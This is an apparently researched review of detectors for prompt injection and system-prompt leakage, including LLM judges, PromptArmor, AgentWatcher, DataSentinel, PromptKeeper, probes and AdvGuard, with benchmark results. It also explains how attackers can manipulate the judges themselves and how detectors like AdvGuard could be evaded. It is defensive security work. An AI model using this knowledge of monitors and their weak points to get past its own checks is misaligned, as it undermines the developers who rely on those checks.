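Their prompt begins with instructions that give the model the role of a security classifier, forbid it to carry out the user's task, define prompt injection in ten numbered rules and specify the format of its answer. The user's task comes next, followed by the untrusted text between a start marker and an end marker. The last item is the answer or action that the assistant has produced from that text, which is unavailable if the judge runs before the assistant reads the text.

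The judge writes a few words of reasoning, then either "No", or "Yes" and a copy of the injected instruction. An ordinary program searches the reply for the verdict. If the judge flags the cushions, the program can stop the assistant before it changes the basket.

Some judges return a score as well as a verdict. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge built at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The judge assigns the message to a category, estimates the potential harm, writes a criticism of its own draft verdict, and then gives a final verdict with low, medium or high confidence. A program converts an attack verdict to 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 and a safe verdict to 0.4, 0.2 or 0, so the developer can set a threshold. Only six scores are possible, and a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of an attack.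 The same message can also receive different verdicts on different runs, even at the setting that minimises randomness.

### What the user's task adds

The request for cushions contains no suspicious wording, and customers often type similar requests. A judge can recognize it as an injection because this customer asked only for a summary. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025) relies on this kind of mismatch. An injected instruction usually diverts the model from the user's task, so a judge that knows the task can flag the instruction even if its wording is harmless.

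Giving the judge the user's task can also prevent false alarms. If a customer asks how to assemble a bench, the judge can treat the instructions in an assembly guide as part of the task, while PIShield might flag them. Wang and colleagues instruct their judge to accept instructions that are necessary for the user's task.

The comparison is less useful against the camouflaged business notes that Pai studied, because a note that states a false price gives no order that departs from the task. The comparison can also fail on honest messages. In one of Wang and colleagues' test cases, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and the inbox contained an email from Alice asking for a light bulb and offering her account details for the payment. The judge flagged the email, although the benchmark counts it as benign. Wang and colleagues conclude that it can be inherently difficult to tell malicious instructions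 from benign ones without knowing whether the source is trustworthy. Their rules exempt content from a source that the user has named, but the exemption would also cover malicious content if an attacker controlled that source.

### From a naive question to PromptArmor

Early results made LLM judges look impractical. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, asked GPT-4 whether it would allow a text to be sent to a chatbot. GPT-4 caught all of the benchmark's strongest attacks, which combined several techniques, but also rejected 15 to 93 per cent of clean texts, depending on the application's task.

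Liu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's training had made it too cautious. The question it was asked may also have contributed to the false positives, because it did not mention injection. The two highest false-positive rates, 93 and 83 per cent, came from datasets for testing hate-speech and spam detection, so GPT-4 may have rejected many of those texts for their content.

Shi and colleagues blame such results on older models and poorly designed prompts. Their detector, PromptArmor, prompts an off-the-shelf model to detect whether a text contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected part. A program then deletes that part from the text. Since the copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, the program searches for the same words in the same order, with any characters between them. The agent receives the cleaned text and can still finish the user's task.

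Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents for banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and pairs users' tasks with attackers' goals in 629 combinations. They used GPT-4.1 to run the agents and tried four well-known styles of injection. In the table below, an attacker's goal counts as achieved if any of the four styles worked, while the other columns are averages over the four.

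| Defence | False positives | Missed attacks | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 68.7% | 0.5% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 76.4% | 0.1% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 28.4% | 22.0% | 29.7% | 18.9% |

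GPT-4.1 recognised nearly all of these injections when it acted as a judge, even though it followed many of them when it ran the agent. A model can therefore be good at detecting attacks that it is vulnerable to in another role.

With the three stronger judges, the agents also completed more of the users' tasks, because PromptArmor removed the injected text and left the rest in place. Shi and colleagues measured task completion only under attack. Wang and colleagues later measured it without attacks and found that PromptArmor left it unchanged at 73 per cent.

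Error rates varied widely between models. GPT-3.5 could not interpret the term "prompt injection" and missed 60.2 per cent of attacks when the prompt did not define it. Adding a definition reduced this to 15.7 per cent but raised false positives from 0.1 to 11.2 per cent. The smallest open-weight Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 62.6 per cent of clean texts. When it reasoned before answering, it instead missed 75.7 per cent of attacks. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 26.6 per cent without reasoning and 15.8 per cent with it, while the 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors either way.

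AgentDojo was public before OpenAI released GPT-4.1, so the model might have been trained on it. Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue the beginnings of AgentDojo's texts, and only 3.5 per cent of the continuations closely resembled the originals. This makes word-for-word memorisation unlikely, but GPT-4.1 could still have learned the four styles of attack from other sources.

Shi and colleagues also ran an automated search for attacks that would succeed against an agent protected by PromptArmor. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, PromptArmor missed 2.3 per cent of the best attacks, and the attackers achieved 0.3 per cent of their goals. However, these attacks were weaker even against an unprotected agent, where they achieved 37 per cent of the goals, compared with 70 per cent for attacks that the same search had found without PromptArmor in place.

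Wang and colleagues' test of PromptArmor was much less favourable. On a sample of AgentDojo cases, PromptArmor lowered attack success only from 22 per cent to 14 or 15 per cent, depending on the attack. On long government reports, it lowered the success of one attack from 86 to 85 per cent. A weaker judge model could plausibly explain the AgentDojo result, because the attacks overlapped with those of Shi and colleagues. On the reports, the task was also harder because GPT-5 had written each injection to match the surrounding document. PromptArmor's near-perfect scores therefore apply only to the models and attacks tested, and a developer who changes the judge model should test PromptArmor again.

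### Judges in a live service

Le and colleagues tested their judge on 929 messages. The 770 benign ones came from real users of Singapore's public service chatbots and included deliberately difficult cases. In one, a user demands a change to the "system prompt" but only wants answers of at most 600 characters. The other 159 were attacks that GPT-4o wrote and repeatedly refined against the chatbots. It did not refine them against the judges, so the test did not include an attacker who adapts to the judges.

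The table shows five of the judges alongside two trained classifiers and gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that OpenAI trained to apply written safety policies. The false-positive rates follow from the precision and recall that Le and colleagues report.

| Detector | Recall | False positives | F1 | Seconds per message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard | 15.7% | 4.8% | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 39.6% | 17.3% | 0.35 | 0.04 |
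| gpt-oss-safeguard | 73.6% | 1.9% | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 86.8% | 3.9% | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 91.8% | 4.8% | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 83.0% | 1.9% | 0.86 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 89.3% | 3.6% | 0.86 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 as judge | 78.6% | 0.4% | 0.87 | 4.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest F1, but it missed 34 of the 159 attacks, while Gemini 3 Flash missed only 13. GPT-5.1 raised 3 false alarms, compared with 37 for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer would have to choose between them based on how much harm each kind of error would do. The Singapore service uses Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the fastest judges.

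The comparison with the trained classifiers favours the judge, because its instructions describe the same broad categories that Le and colleagues used to define attacks. They count jailbreaks and requests for harmful methods as attacks. One of their sample attacks asks how a community can organise against government policies, and it contains no injection or request for the system prompt. Meta, however, designed Prompt Guard 2 to flag attempts to override instructions.

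The form the judge fills in appears to help. Le and colleagues compared their prompt with one from OpenAI's Guardrails library, which asks directly for a verdict and a confidence score, and theirs gave a higher F1 with every model they tried. Letting the models reason privately before filling in the form lowered F1 in every case.

Combining judges helped only a little. Le and colleagues computed a weighted average of the models' scores. They chose the weights and threshold on four fifths of the data, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been tested. GPT-5.1 alone had an average F1 of 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised it to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 0.901. But six of the ten pairs did worse than their better member alone, and every group of four did worse than the best trio within it. With only 159 attacks, a gain of 0.02 in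 F1 comes from a handful of messages. Picking the best of 25 combinations also makes the gain look larger than it would be on new data.

### Arguments for and against

*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) describes a system in which one model argues that a text is an injection, another argues that it is benign, and a third reads both arguments and gives the verdict. Wu and Maslowski compared this system with a single model that judges the text directly, using three small models that a company could run on its own computers. They measured recall on 5,000 attack emails from a public hacking challenge and false positives on 330 of NotInject's harmless prompts.

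| Model | Recall, single judge | Recall, court | False positives, single judge | False positives, court |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The court gave fewer false alarms with Gemma and Llama but missed many more attacks. Phi did slightly better with the court, though it still missed about three quarters of the attacks. On another collection, the court caught fewer jailbreaks with all three models.

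Wu and Maslowski suggest that a single judge often starts its reply by assuming a verdict, while the court must consider the innocent explanation. The figures would look much the same if the court just flagged inputs less readily, which a developer can achieve more easily by raising the threshold. They also tuned the prompts only on Gemma, which may have put the other two models at a disadvantage, and they did not test attackers who adapt.

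### Written rules applied by a model

*AgentWatcher*, subtitled "A Rule-based Prompt Injection Monitor", uses rules written as English sentences, and a language model decides whether a text breaks them. One rule covers requests for work beyond the user's task. The fixed patterns of a typical rule-based filter could not apply this rule, because whether a request goes beyond the task depends on what the user asked for.

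AgentWatcher first shortens the text that the judge has to read. It passes the user's task, the retrieved text and the agent's proposed action to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then uses that model's attention weights to find the three passages, each about 200 tokens long, that most influenced the action. The judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads only these passages. Wang and colleagues trained it further on 20,000 examples, half of them with injections, rewarding it for copying out the injected text accurately or for answering "No" when there was none.

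On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22 per cent to 1 per cent or less, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 73 to 71 per cent. On six collections of long documents, no attack succeeded more than 6 per cent of the time, compared with up to 89 per cent without a defence. The extra training contributed little, since an untrained monitor with the same rules let through at most 2 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo and 7 per cent on the long documents. Rules written by GPT-4o-mini worked about as well as those written by people.

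Each check took 8.2 seconds on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend running it only before risky actions. For example, a coding agent could read files without a check but would need one before using a password.

### The judge reads the attack too

Marco Buono objected in 2022 that an attacker can write instructions to the detector as well as to the application. His objection applies to every judge described so far, because a judge's verdict depends on everything it reads.

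*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver, an automated attack on judges that choose the best of several answers. The attack searches for text that makes the judge select the attacker's answer. Its developers also tested three existing detectors as protection for the judge, and these missed between 40 and 100 per cent of the attacks. A judge that screens for injections has the same weakness as one that chooses between answers, because the text it reads can manipulate it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) evaluates filters placed in front of a judge, one of which is another language model. That model also reads the attacker's text, so it can have the same weakness.

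One defence is to mark the untrusted text clearly. Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on code-completion tasks with injections that also tried to influence the monitor. They wrote four kinds by hand, including false statements about what counts as an injection and imitations of the markers. Two automated searches looked for injections that would steer both the application and the monitor. Between 3 and 9 per cent of these attacks succeeded, compared with 21 to 60 per cent without AgentWatcher. Ordinary attacks on the same tasks succeeded 2 to 3 per cent of the time against AgentWatcher, so adapting the attacks made them somewhat more successful.

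Wang and colleagues credit the markers for this resistance. But markers are only more text, and their record is mixed when developers use them to protect the application itself. In the 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, quotation marks around the data lowered the average success score of attacks on GPT-4 from 0.75 to 0.48. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found that markers lowered attack success only from 54.5 to 51.5 per cent. A judge may do better because it is told to examine the marked text rather than use it. The monitor's detailed rules could also explain part of the resistance that Wang and colleagues credit to the markers.

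Developers can also require a strict output format, as both Wang and colleagues and Le and colleagues do. This lets a program reject a reply that performs another task instead. But a judge steered to the wrong verdict can still give it in the correct format.

If a program cannot find a verdict in the judge's reply, it can treat the reply as an alarm. This catches attacks that disrupt the judge without producing a clean "No". But it also turns every malfunction into a false alarm, which an attacker could exploit just to stop the assistant from working.

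Google went further with the AI agent in its Chrome browser by keeping unfiltered web content away from the judge. Google's *Chrome Security* post acknowledges that a model exposed to untrusted web pages is inherently vulnerable to indirect injection. The company announced this judge, the User Alignment Critic, in December 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Google adds layered defenses to Chrome* (2025). The critic checks a description of each action that the agent proposes and can veto any action that does not serve the user's goal.

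A similar critic at the furniture shop could block the cushions without reading the review, because the customer had asked only for a summary. But if an injected review only made the summary more flattering, there would be no strange action for the critic to veto. Google acknowledges in TechRadar's *Google adds prompt injection defenses to Chrome* that its critic has less context, but says the critic's job is also simpler.

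### A small task with a secret answer

Known-answer detection uses a language model's weakness to injection to detect injections. The detector asks a model to repeat a random string and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspicious text. If the text is an ordinary review, the model should return the string. If the review contains an injection, the model may follow it and fail to return the string. The attacker doesn't know the string, so the injection can't simply supply it. The program flags any unexpected reply, so it never has to interpret a verdict.

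In the 2023 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested known-answer detection with GPT-4 as the detector model and a seven-character string for it to repeat. The detector missed at most 12 per cent of the strongest attacks in any of seven applications. It raised no false alarms in six of them and flagged 7 per cent of clean texts in the seventh. This was far better than asking GPT-4 the naive question. The detector did worse on simpler attacks, missing between 53 and 86 per cent of three kinds when the application's task was to correct grammar. The missed injections did not override the request to repeat the string, but most of them still worked on the application.

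*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tries to close this gap by making the detector model easier to hijack. Training alternates between two steps. The first searches for injections that control the application's model but still let the detector return its string. The second trains the detector to fail to return the string when it reads those injections, but still return it for clean text.

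In its developers' tests, DataSentinel had a false-positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7 per cent of attacks across nine existing kinds. It was weaker when the attacker's task was the same as the user's. A spammer, for example, may only want a spam filter to return the wrong label, and can use misleading data to do this without adding an instruction that would distract the detector.

DataSentinel did worse in later tests. Shi and colleagues found that it missed 48.8 per cent of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. In Wang and colleagues' tests on long documents, it stopped most attacks but also made the application worse at ordinary tasks. With no attack present, the application's score for finding a given passage fell from 100 to 8 per cent.

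DataSentinel also works poorly against system-prompt leakage. Yang and colleagues found that it flagged only 38.3 per cent of the leakage queries in their test set. They explain that such queries often just ask for the hidden instructions and lack the signs of hijacking that DataSentinel was trained to detect. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) concludes that known-answer detection has a structural flaw that fine-tuning cannot easily fix, and attackers who know the method can defeat DataSentinel too.

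## How is a leak detected in a reply or across a conversation?

A leak detector can test whether a reply depends on the system prompt, read the model's internal state before the reply begins, or compare a user's messages with one another. It can't rely on the signs of hijacking that DataSentinel detects.

### How often applications leak

In June 2026, Yang and colleagues published their survey of 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and services run by ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category. They sent each one a set of leakage queries from public security communities, repeating every query ten times.

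An outsider can't compare a reply with a hidden prompt, so the researchers asked the developers they could reach to confirm leaks. For the other applications, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies to a query agreed in content and two researchers independently confirmed it from the logs. This rules out most invented prompts, because a model that makes up its instructions tends to vary them between replies. It is less effective when a model consistently describes what the application obviously does.

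By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 89 per cent. The rate ranged from 81 per cent on the best platform to 93.5 per cent on the worst. (Yang and colleagues do not say which platform had which rate.)

About 52 per cent of the leaking applications had a system prompt that told the model to keep it secret. This figure alone doesn't show whether such instructions help, because it includes no comparison with applications that did not leak. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using 212 system prompts, with and without an added secrecy instruction. The instruction reduced the share of replies that leaked only from 28.8 to 26.4 per cent.

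Every leaked prompt in the survey contained the application's working rules, which would help a competitor copy the application. More damaging contents were much rarer. About 5 per cent of the leaking applications disclosed details of their tools and workflows, and a similar share disclosed private documents. Another 2.9 per cent exposed the developer's personal data, such as a home address, and 1.6 per cent, or about 17 applications, exposed access keys or similar secrets. One popular travel planner had the key to a mapping service in its prompt. The developer cancelled the key after Yang and colleagues reported the leak.

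### Protection and usefulness

Yang and colleagues built the LeakBench benchmark to measure both how well a defence protects the system prompt and how much it harms ordinary replies. Both measures are needed because removing the system prompt would prevent every leak but also stop the application from doing its job. The benchmark contains 50 system prompts from public sources, 200 attack queries for each of three open-weight models, and about 100 ordinary questions for each system prompt. A language model scores, from 1 to 10, how much of the prompt each attack revealed and how good the replies to ordinary questions are.

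They tested seven defences. Four add text to the system prompt, such as a decoy prompt or a long meaningless prefix. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with learned vectors that steer the model, so the model has no prompt text to quote. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) describes the seventh defence, the only detector, which checks the model's replies. The table shows the scores on two of the models.

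| Defence | Leakage, Llama 2 7B | Usefulness, Llama 2 7B | Leakage, Llama 3.1 8B | Usefulness, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Four kinds of added text | 5.4–6.1 | 7.1–7.6 | 5.6–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.1 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| SysVec | 1.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The defences that only add text kept the application useful but leaked much of the prompt, while the learned vectors stopped nearly all leakage but made the replies much worse. PromptKeeper had middling results on Llama 2. On Llama 3.1, it made the application less useful and leaked about as much as the defences that only add text.

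Yang and colleagues also studied why secrecy instructions fail. In successful attacks, the model gave little attention to the secrecy instruction and much more to the attacker's query, starting with the first token of the reply. Their defence, AREA, inserts learned vectors after the instruction to draw attention back to it. On Llama 3.1 it scored 1.4 for leakage and 7.1 for usefulness, a better combination than any of the seven other defences. But AREA prevents leaks instead of detecting them, and the developer must train it separately for every system prompt.

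### Testing whether a reply depends on the prompt

To catch leaks that don't quote the system prompt, PromptKeeper measures how likely a model is to produce the reply when given that prompt.

A language model gives every token a probability before writing it. Let p be the system prompt, q the user's query and r₁ to rₙ the tokens of the reply. PromptKeeper computes the average log-probability of those tokens:

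M = (1/n) × [log P(r₁ | p, q) + log P(r₂ | p, q, r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | p, q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)]

M is never above zero, and a value close to zero means the reply was highly predictable to the model. A reply that recites the prompt should score close to zero, because the model can copy each token from text already in its context.

To interpret M, the developer needs two sets of sample replies, collected before the application goes live. The model writes one set without the system prompt, so those replies can't leak it. It writes the other with the prompt in place, in answer to queries designed to extract it. Jiang and colleagues fit a bell curve to the values of M in each set and compare the heights of the two curves at the value for a new reply:

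Λ = height of the "leak" curve at M ÷ height of the "no leak" curve at M

In an invented example for the furniture shop, leaking replies have an average M of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and safe replies average −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A new reply with an M of −0.4 has a Λ of about 46, which strongly suggests a leak. A reply with an M of −1.1 has a Λ of about 0.0005.

PromptKeeper uses a hypothesis test whose starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that the reply leaks. It lets a reply through only if Λ is below a cut-off, which the developer sets so that a chosen share of leaking replies, α, would pass. Jiang and colleagues normally set α to 5 per cent. In the shop, this puts the cut-off at about 2.4, so PromptKeeper flags any reply with an M above roughly −0.63.

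Choosing α therefore sets the detector's recall, here 95 per cent, if real leaks resemble the sample ones. The false-positive rate depends on how much the two curves overlap, so α alone does not determine it. The test adds almost no delay because the model already computes the probabilities as it writes the reply.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Jiang and colleagues point out that withholding a flagged reply can itself leak information. For example, an attacker could get the shop's assistant to state various possible discounts. If the application blocks only the statement that mentions 15 per cent, the attacker learns that this is the real figure.

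In a test on an email-writing assistant with a secret limit of 100 words, a version of PromptKeeper that returned nothing after an alarm blocked guesses close to the true limit and let the others through. An attacker could therefore find the limit by elimination.

The full version of PromptKeeper has the model answer the query again with a dummy system prompt, which matches the real one in length and language but contains only general instructions. With this prompt, the assistant in the email test repeated wrong guesses as well as right ones. If the application shows replies as the model writes them, PromptKeeper can test the partial text and switch to the dummy prompt midway.

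Jiang and colleagues tested this on 79 real system prompts from the GPT Store, using two kinds of attack. The first used 16 extraction queries, some of which asked for a translation. The second asked only ordinary questions, such as what the assistant can do, and used a separately trained model to try to reconstruct the system prompt from 64 of the answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. F1 measures the word overlap between the real prompt and the text the attacker obtained, from 0 to 100.

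| Defence | F1, extraction queries | F1, ordinary questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 56.3 | 33.6 |
| Secrecy instruction | 55.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-3.5 rewrites suspicious queries | 48.8 | 31.9 |
| Similarity check on the reply, then regeneration | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 |
| No system prompt at all | 12.6 | 22.0 |

The last row shows the lowest score to expect, since even unrelated texts share some words. PromptKeeper came very close to that score on extraction queries. The similarity check also regenerated flagged replies, but it was weak on translated leaks because it compared texts with a model trained mainly on English. Against ordinary questions, PromptKeeper removed most but not all of the attacker's advantage. A check on the user's messages is unlikely to detect this second attack, because real customers ask the same questions.

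These results are much better than PromptKeeper's scores on LeakBench. Jiang and colleagues also reported that replies still followed the system prompt well, while Yang and colleagues found a large loss of usefulness, which they attribute to LeakBench's open-ended questions. Replies to these questions vary more in predictability than PromptKeeper's curves allow for, so many safe replies look like leaks. At the furniture shop, each of these false alarms would replace an answer about the returns policy with one from a generic chatbot. This does not explain the heavy leakage on Llama 3.1. One reason may be that LeakBench also includes attack queries from PLeak's automated search, which Jiang and colleagues did not use.

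PromptKeeper also needs the probability of every token in the reply. Jiang and colleagues note that OpenAI's API gives probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step, so they ran their tests on open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The method is also harder to use when the system prompt changes with each request, because each version needs its own pair of curves.

### Predicting a leak before the reply

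Dong and colleagues tried to detect a leak before the model has written anything. Their detector, like PIShield, is an activation probe that applies logistic regression to the model's activations at the last input token. It predicts whether the model will disclose its system prompt, whereas PIShield predicts whether a text contains an instruction.

To get examples of leaks to train it on, they combined the 212 system prompts with 44 attack queries from a public benchmark. Each model answered every combination 16 times, with some randomness, as is usual for deployed chatbots. On GPT-4o, 37 per cent of the combinations leaked at least once, and many of these would have looked safe in a test that recorded only the model's single most likely reply.

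Across four models this produced almost 600,000 replies, far too many to label by hand. The usual automatic measure is Rouge-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 by how many words they share in the same order. Dong and colleagues checked it against 500 replies that two of them had labelled by hand. With a threshold of 0.46, every reply that Rouge-L flagged was a real leak, but it found only 79 per cent of the leaks. It missed translated and encoded leaks, for example. A language model prompted to label the replies found 93 per cent of the leaks, but 11 per cent of the replies it flagged were not leaks. Some of these announced the system prompt but didn't contain it.

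Dong and colleagues combined the Rouge-L score with the language model's verdict. A reply counts as a leak if its Rouge-L score exceeds 0.46. Otherwise, it counts only if the language model judges it a leak and gives a reason that mentions translation or encoding. This combination found 95 per cent of the leaks in the hand-labelled set, and 99 per cent of its alarms were correct. These figures are probably slightly too high because the rules were developed using the same 500 replies.

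These labels still miss some leaks that a developer would care about. A thorough paraphrase in the same language can score below the threshold, and it contains no translation or encoding for the language model to mention. The labelling instructions also count a reply as a leak only if it reveals the whole system prompt, so a reply that disclosed only the shop assistant's discount rule would count as safe.

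The probe uses the last token's vectors from three consecutive layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. A combination of system prompt and attack counts as risky if any of the sampled replies leaked. When neither the system prompt nor the attack had appeared in training, AUROC was 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.90 for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. All the inputs in this test were attacks, so the probe had to separate those that would work from those that would fail, which is harder than telling attacks from customers' questions.

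Dong and colleagues then compared the probe with checks on the finished reply. They used seven attacks, all requests for the prompt in translated or encoded form, along with 16 ordinary questions for each system prompt. The false-positive rates in the table follow from the precision and recall they report, and cover ordinary questions and failed attacks together.

| Detector | Recall | False positives |
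|---|---:|---:|
| Rouge-L, threshold 0.8 | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Rouge-L, threshold 0.4 | 65.9% | 1.4% |
| Language model reads the reply | 99.5% | 8.6% |
| Probe | 89.1% | 2.3% |

The language model's recall is hard to interpret because the same model, given the same instructions, helped produce the labels. The probe also had an advantage, because the seven attacks came from the collection Dong and colleagues used to train it. Even so, the table shows that text matching is poor at detecting a prompt leaked in altered form. The probe also uses less compute than either alternative, because the application can stop before generating a reply.

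The probe did less well on queries from PLeak. Only 46 of the 1,632 produced a leak, and the probe separated these from the failures with an AUROC of 0.845. Dong and colleagues suggest that the strange text produced by automated search differs too much from the hand-written attacks in the training data.

A developer can also use the probe to choose between wordings of a system prompt. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase five prompts ten times each. One prompt asked the model to play an old woman who gives advice on home remedies. Under the same attacks, each of its rephrasings leaked between 228 and 462 times. The probe's predictions closely followed the number of leaks across the five prompts. As with BASIS, however, the developer needs access to the internals of the model that writes the replies.

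### Linking the messages in a session

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues published in October 2026, uses only the user's messages, not the model's internals or its replies. It has four steps.

The first is a trained classifier, another version of DeBERTa, which scores each message on its own. AdvGuard blocks any message that scores above 0.8. This step is for direct requests and other attempts recognisable from a single message.

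The second step builds a graph of the messages that passed. A small language model turns each message into a vector, and AdvGuard compares it with the vectors of earlier messages in the session. If the closest one is similar enough, AdvGuard links the two messages and weights the link by their similarity. It sets the required similarity using 10,000 ordinary queries, so that unrelated messages usually stay unlinked. An attacker who keeps rewording a question about the assistant's rules should produce a growing cluster, while a customer who asks about a bench, then delivery, then a parasol should leave mostly isolated points.

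Each cluster's score is the sum of its link weights. Five messages joined by four links of 0.8 would score 3.2. The third step applies Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers, to the highest-scoring cluster:

G = (highest score − mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If G is too large to plausibly be due to chance, AdvGuard passes the cluster to the fourth step. Size alone is not enough, because a customer who spends an hour refining the wording of a gift card could also produce a large cluster.

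In the fourth step, AdvGuard examines the cluster's shape, because a chain, in which each message resembles the one before it, can have the same total score as a star, in which many messages resemble a single one. AdvGuard converts the cluster into a second graph, in which every link becomes a point and two points are joined if their links shared a message. A graph neural network, a classifier that combines information from neighbouring points, then labels the cluster as an attack or as benign. It receives only the similarities and connections, not the text of the messages. If it detects an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further messages in the session.

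AdvGuard runs the last two steps only when a cluster contains 30 messages, and repeats them after every ten new ones. In one test, recall was 98 per cent with this minimum, compared with 62 per cent with a minimum of ten.

AdvGuard refuses openly, which PromptKeeper is designed to avoid. Open refusals are less risky for AdvGuard because it never reads the system prompt or the reply, so they can't confirm a guess about what the prompt contains. They can still show an attacker which messages look suspicious.

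### AdvGuard's results

Nayan and colleagues mixed attack queries with nine times as many benign ones from five public collections, which included maths problems, film reviews and general instructions. The attacks came from a set of paraphrased requests, PromptFuzz (which mutates known attacks), and the automated systems LeakAgent and PLeak. The team compared AdvGuard with Prompt Guard 2 and with LLM Guard, Protect AI's security toolkit. The ranges in the table cover the five benign collections.

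| Attack source | Recall, Prompt Guard 2 | Recall, LLM Guard | Recall, AdvGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paraphrased requests | 95–97% | 92–96% | 91–100% |
| PromptFuzz | 91–95% | 93–95% | 93–100% |
| PLeak | 57% | 77–78% | 94–99% |
| LeakAgent | 35% | 71–72% | 94–100% |

AdvGuard's recall was between 91.14 and 100 per cent overall, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4 per cent. Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged between 3 and 13 per cent of benign queries. AdvGuard was no better than the other two detectors on paraphrased requests in some settings, so its advantage is in detecting automated attacks. Nayan and colleagues trained AdvGuard to detect leakage but used the other detectors as released, which explains part of that advantage. Prompt Guard 2 also looks for an explicit override, which a leakage query doesn't have to contain.

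Ordinary conversations are a harder test than film reviews because a customer's follow-up questions also resemble each other. On three collections of real or simulated conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack message and wrongly flagged between 1.3 and 3.4 per cent of benign ones. When Nayan and colleagues ran the steps separately on these collections, the classifier alone caught 69 per cent of the attack messages, and adding the graph and the outlier test raised this to 100 per cent. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the final step reduced false positives from 6.7 to 3.2 per cent.

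The 100 per cent figure presumably includes messages that AdvGuard recognised as part of an attack only after they had reached the model. AdvGuard can't have stopped every attack message on arrival, because the classifier missed 31 per cent of them and the graph steps can't act on a cluster's first 29 messages.

Leakage scores avoid this difficulty because they measure what the attacker obtained. Nayan and colleagues placed AdvGuard between the attackers and four models, and let PLeak and LeakAgent revise their queries in response to replies and refusals. They compared AdvGuard with several other defences, including PromptKeeper and a plain output filter that removes text matching the system prompt. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5, one of the two models that leaked most without a defence. The "full text" columns give the share of attempts in which the attacker's reconstruction contained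 the whole prompt. The maximum score for similarity in meaning is 1.

| Defence | Full text, PLeak | Similarity, PLeak | Full text, LeakAgent | Similarity, LeakAgent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97% | 0.99 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Output filter | 29% | 0.61 | 33% | 0.63 |
| PromptKeeper | 1% | 0.22 | 3% | 0.21 |
| AdvGuard | 2% | 0.21 | 9% | 0.25 |

Across all four models, the full prompt appeared in 1 to 9 per cent of attempts with AdvGuard, compared with 9 to 33 per cent with the output filter and 74 to 98 per cent without a defence. PromptKeeper did at least as well on this measure, but AdvGuard came close without inspecting any replies, which makes it usable with a rented model.

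### How far these results carry

The attackers in this test reacted to AdvGuard's refusals, but Nayan and colleagues did not design an attack specifically to evade it. PLeak and LeakAgent search for queries that extract more of the prompt, and neither is designed to keep its messages from forming a cluster. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that stylistically diverse queries could weaken the similarity signal. They argue that avoiding every detectable pattern would take an attacker many more queries, but they did not measure this.

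The mixed-query test also included every candidate query that PLeak had generated. A real attacker could run most of the search on a shadow model and send the application only the best few results, which would give AdvGuard far fewer related queries to link. In tests that left each of the four attack sources out of training in turn, average recall on the omitted source was 99.98 per cent, with no false positives. But all four sources produce many related queries, so these tests are weak evidence of how well AdvGuard would detect an attack that needs only a few.

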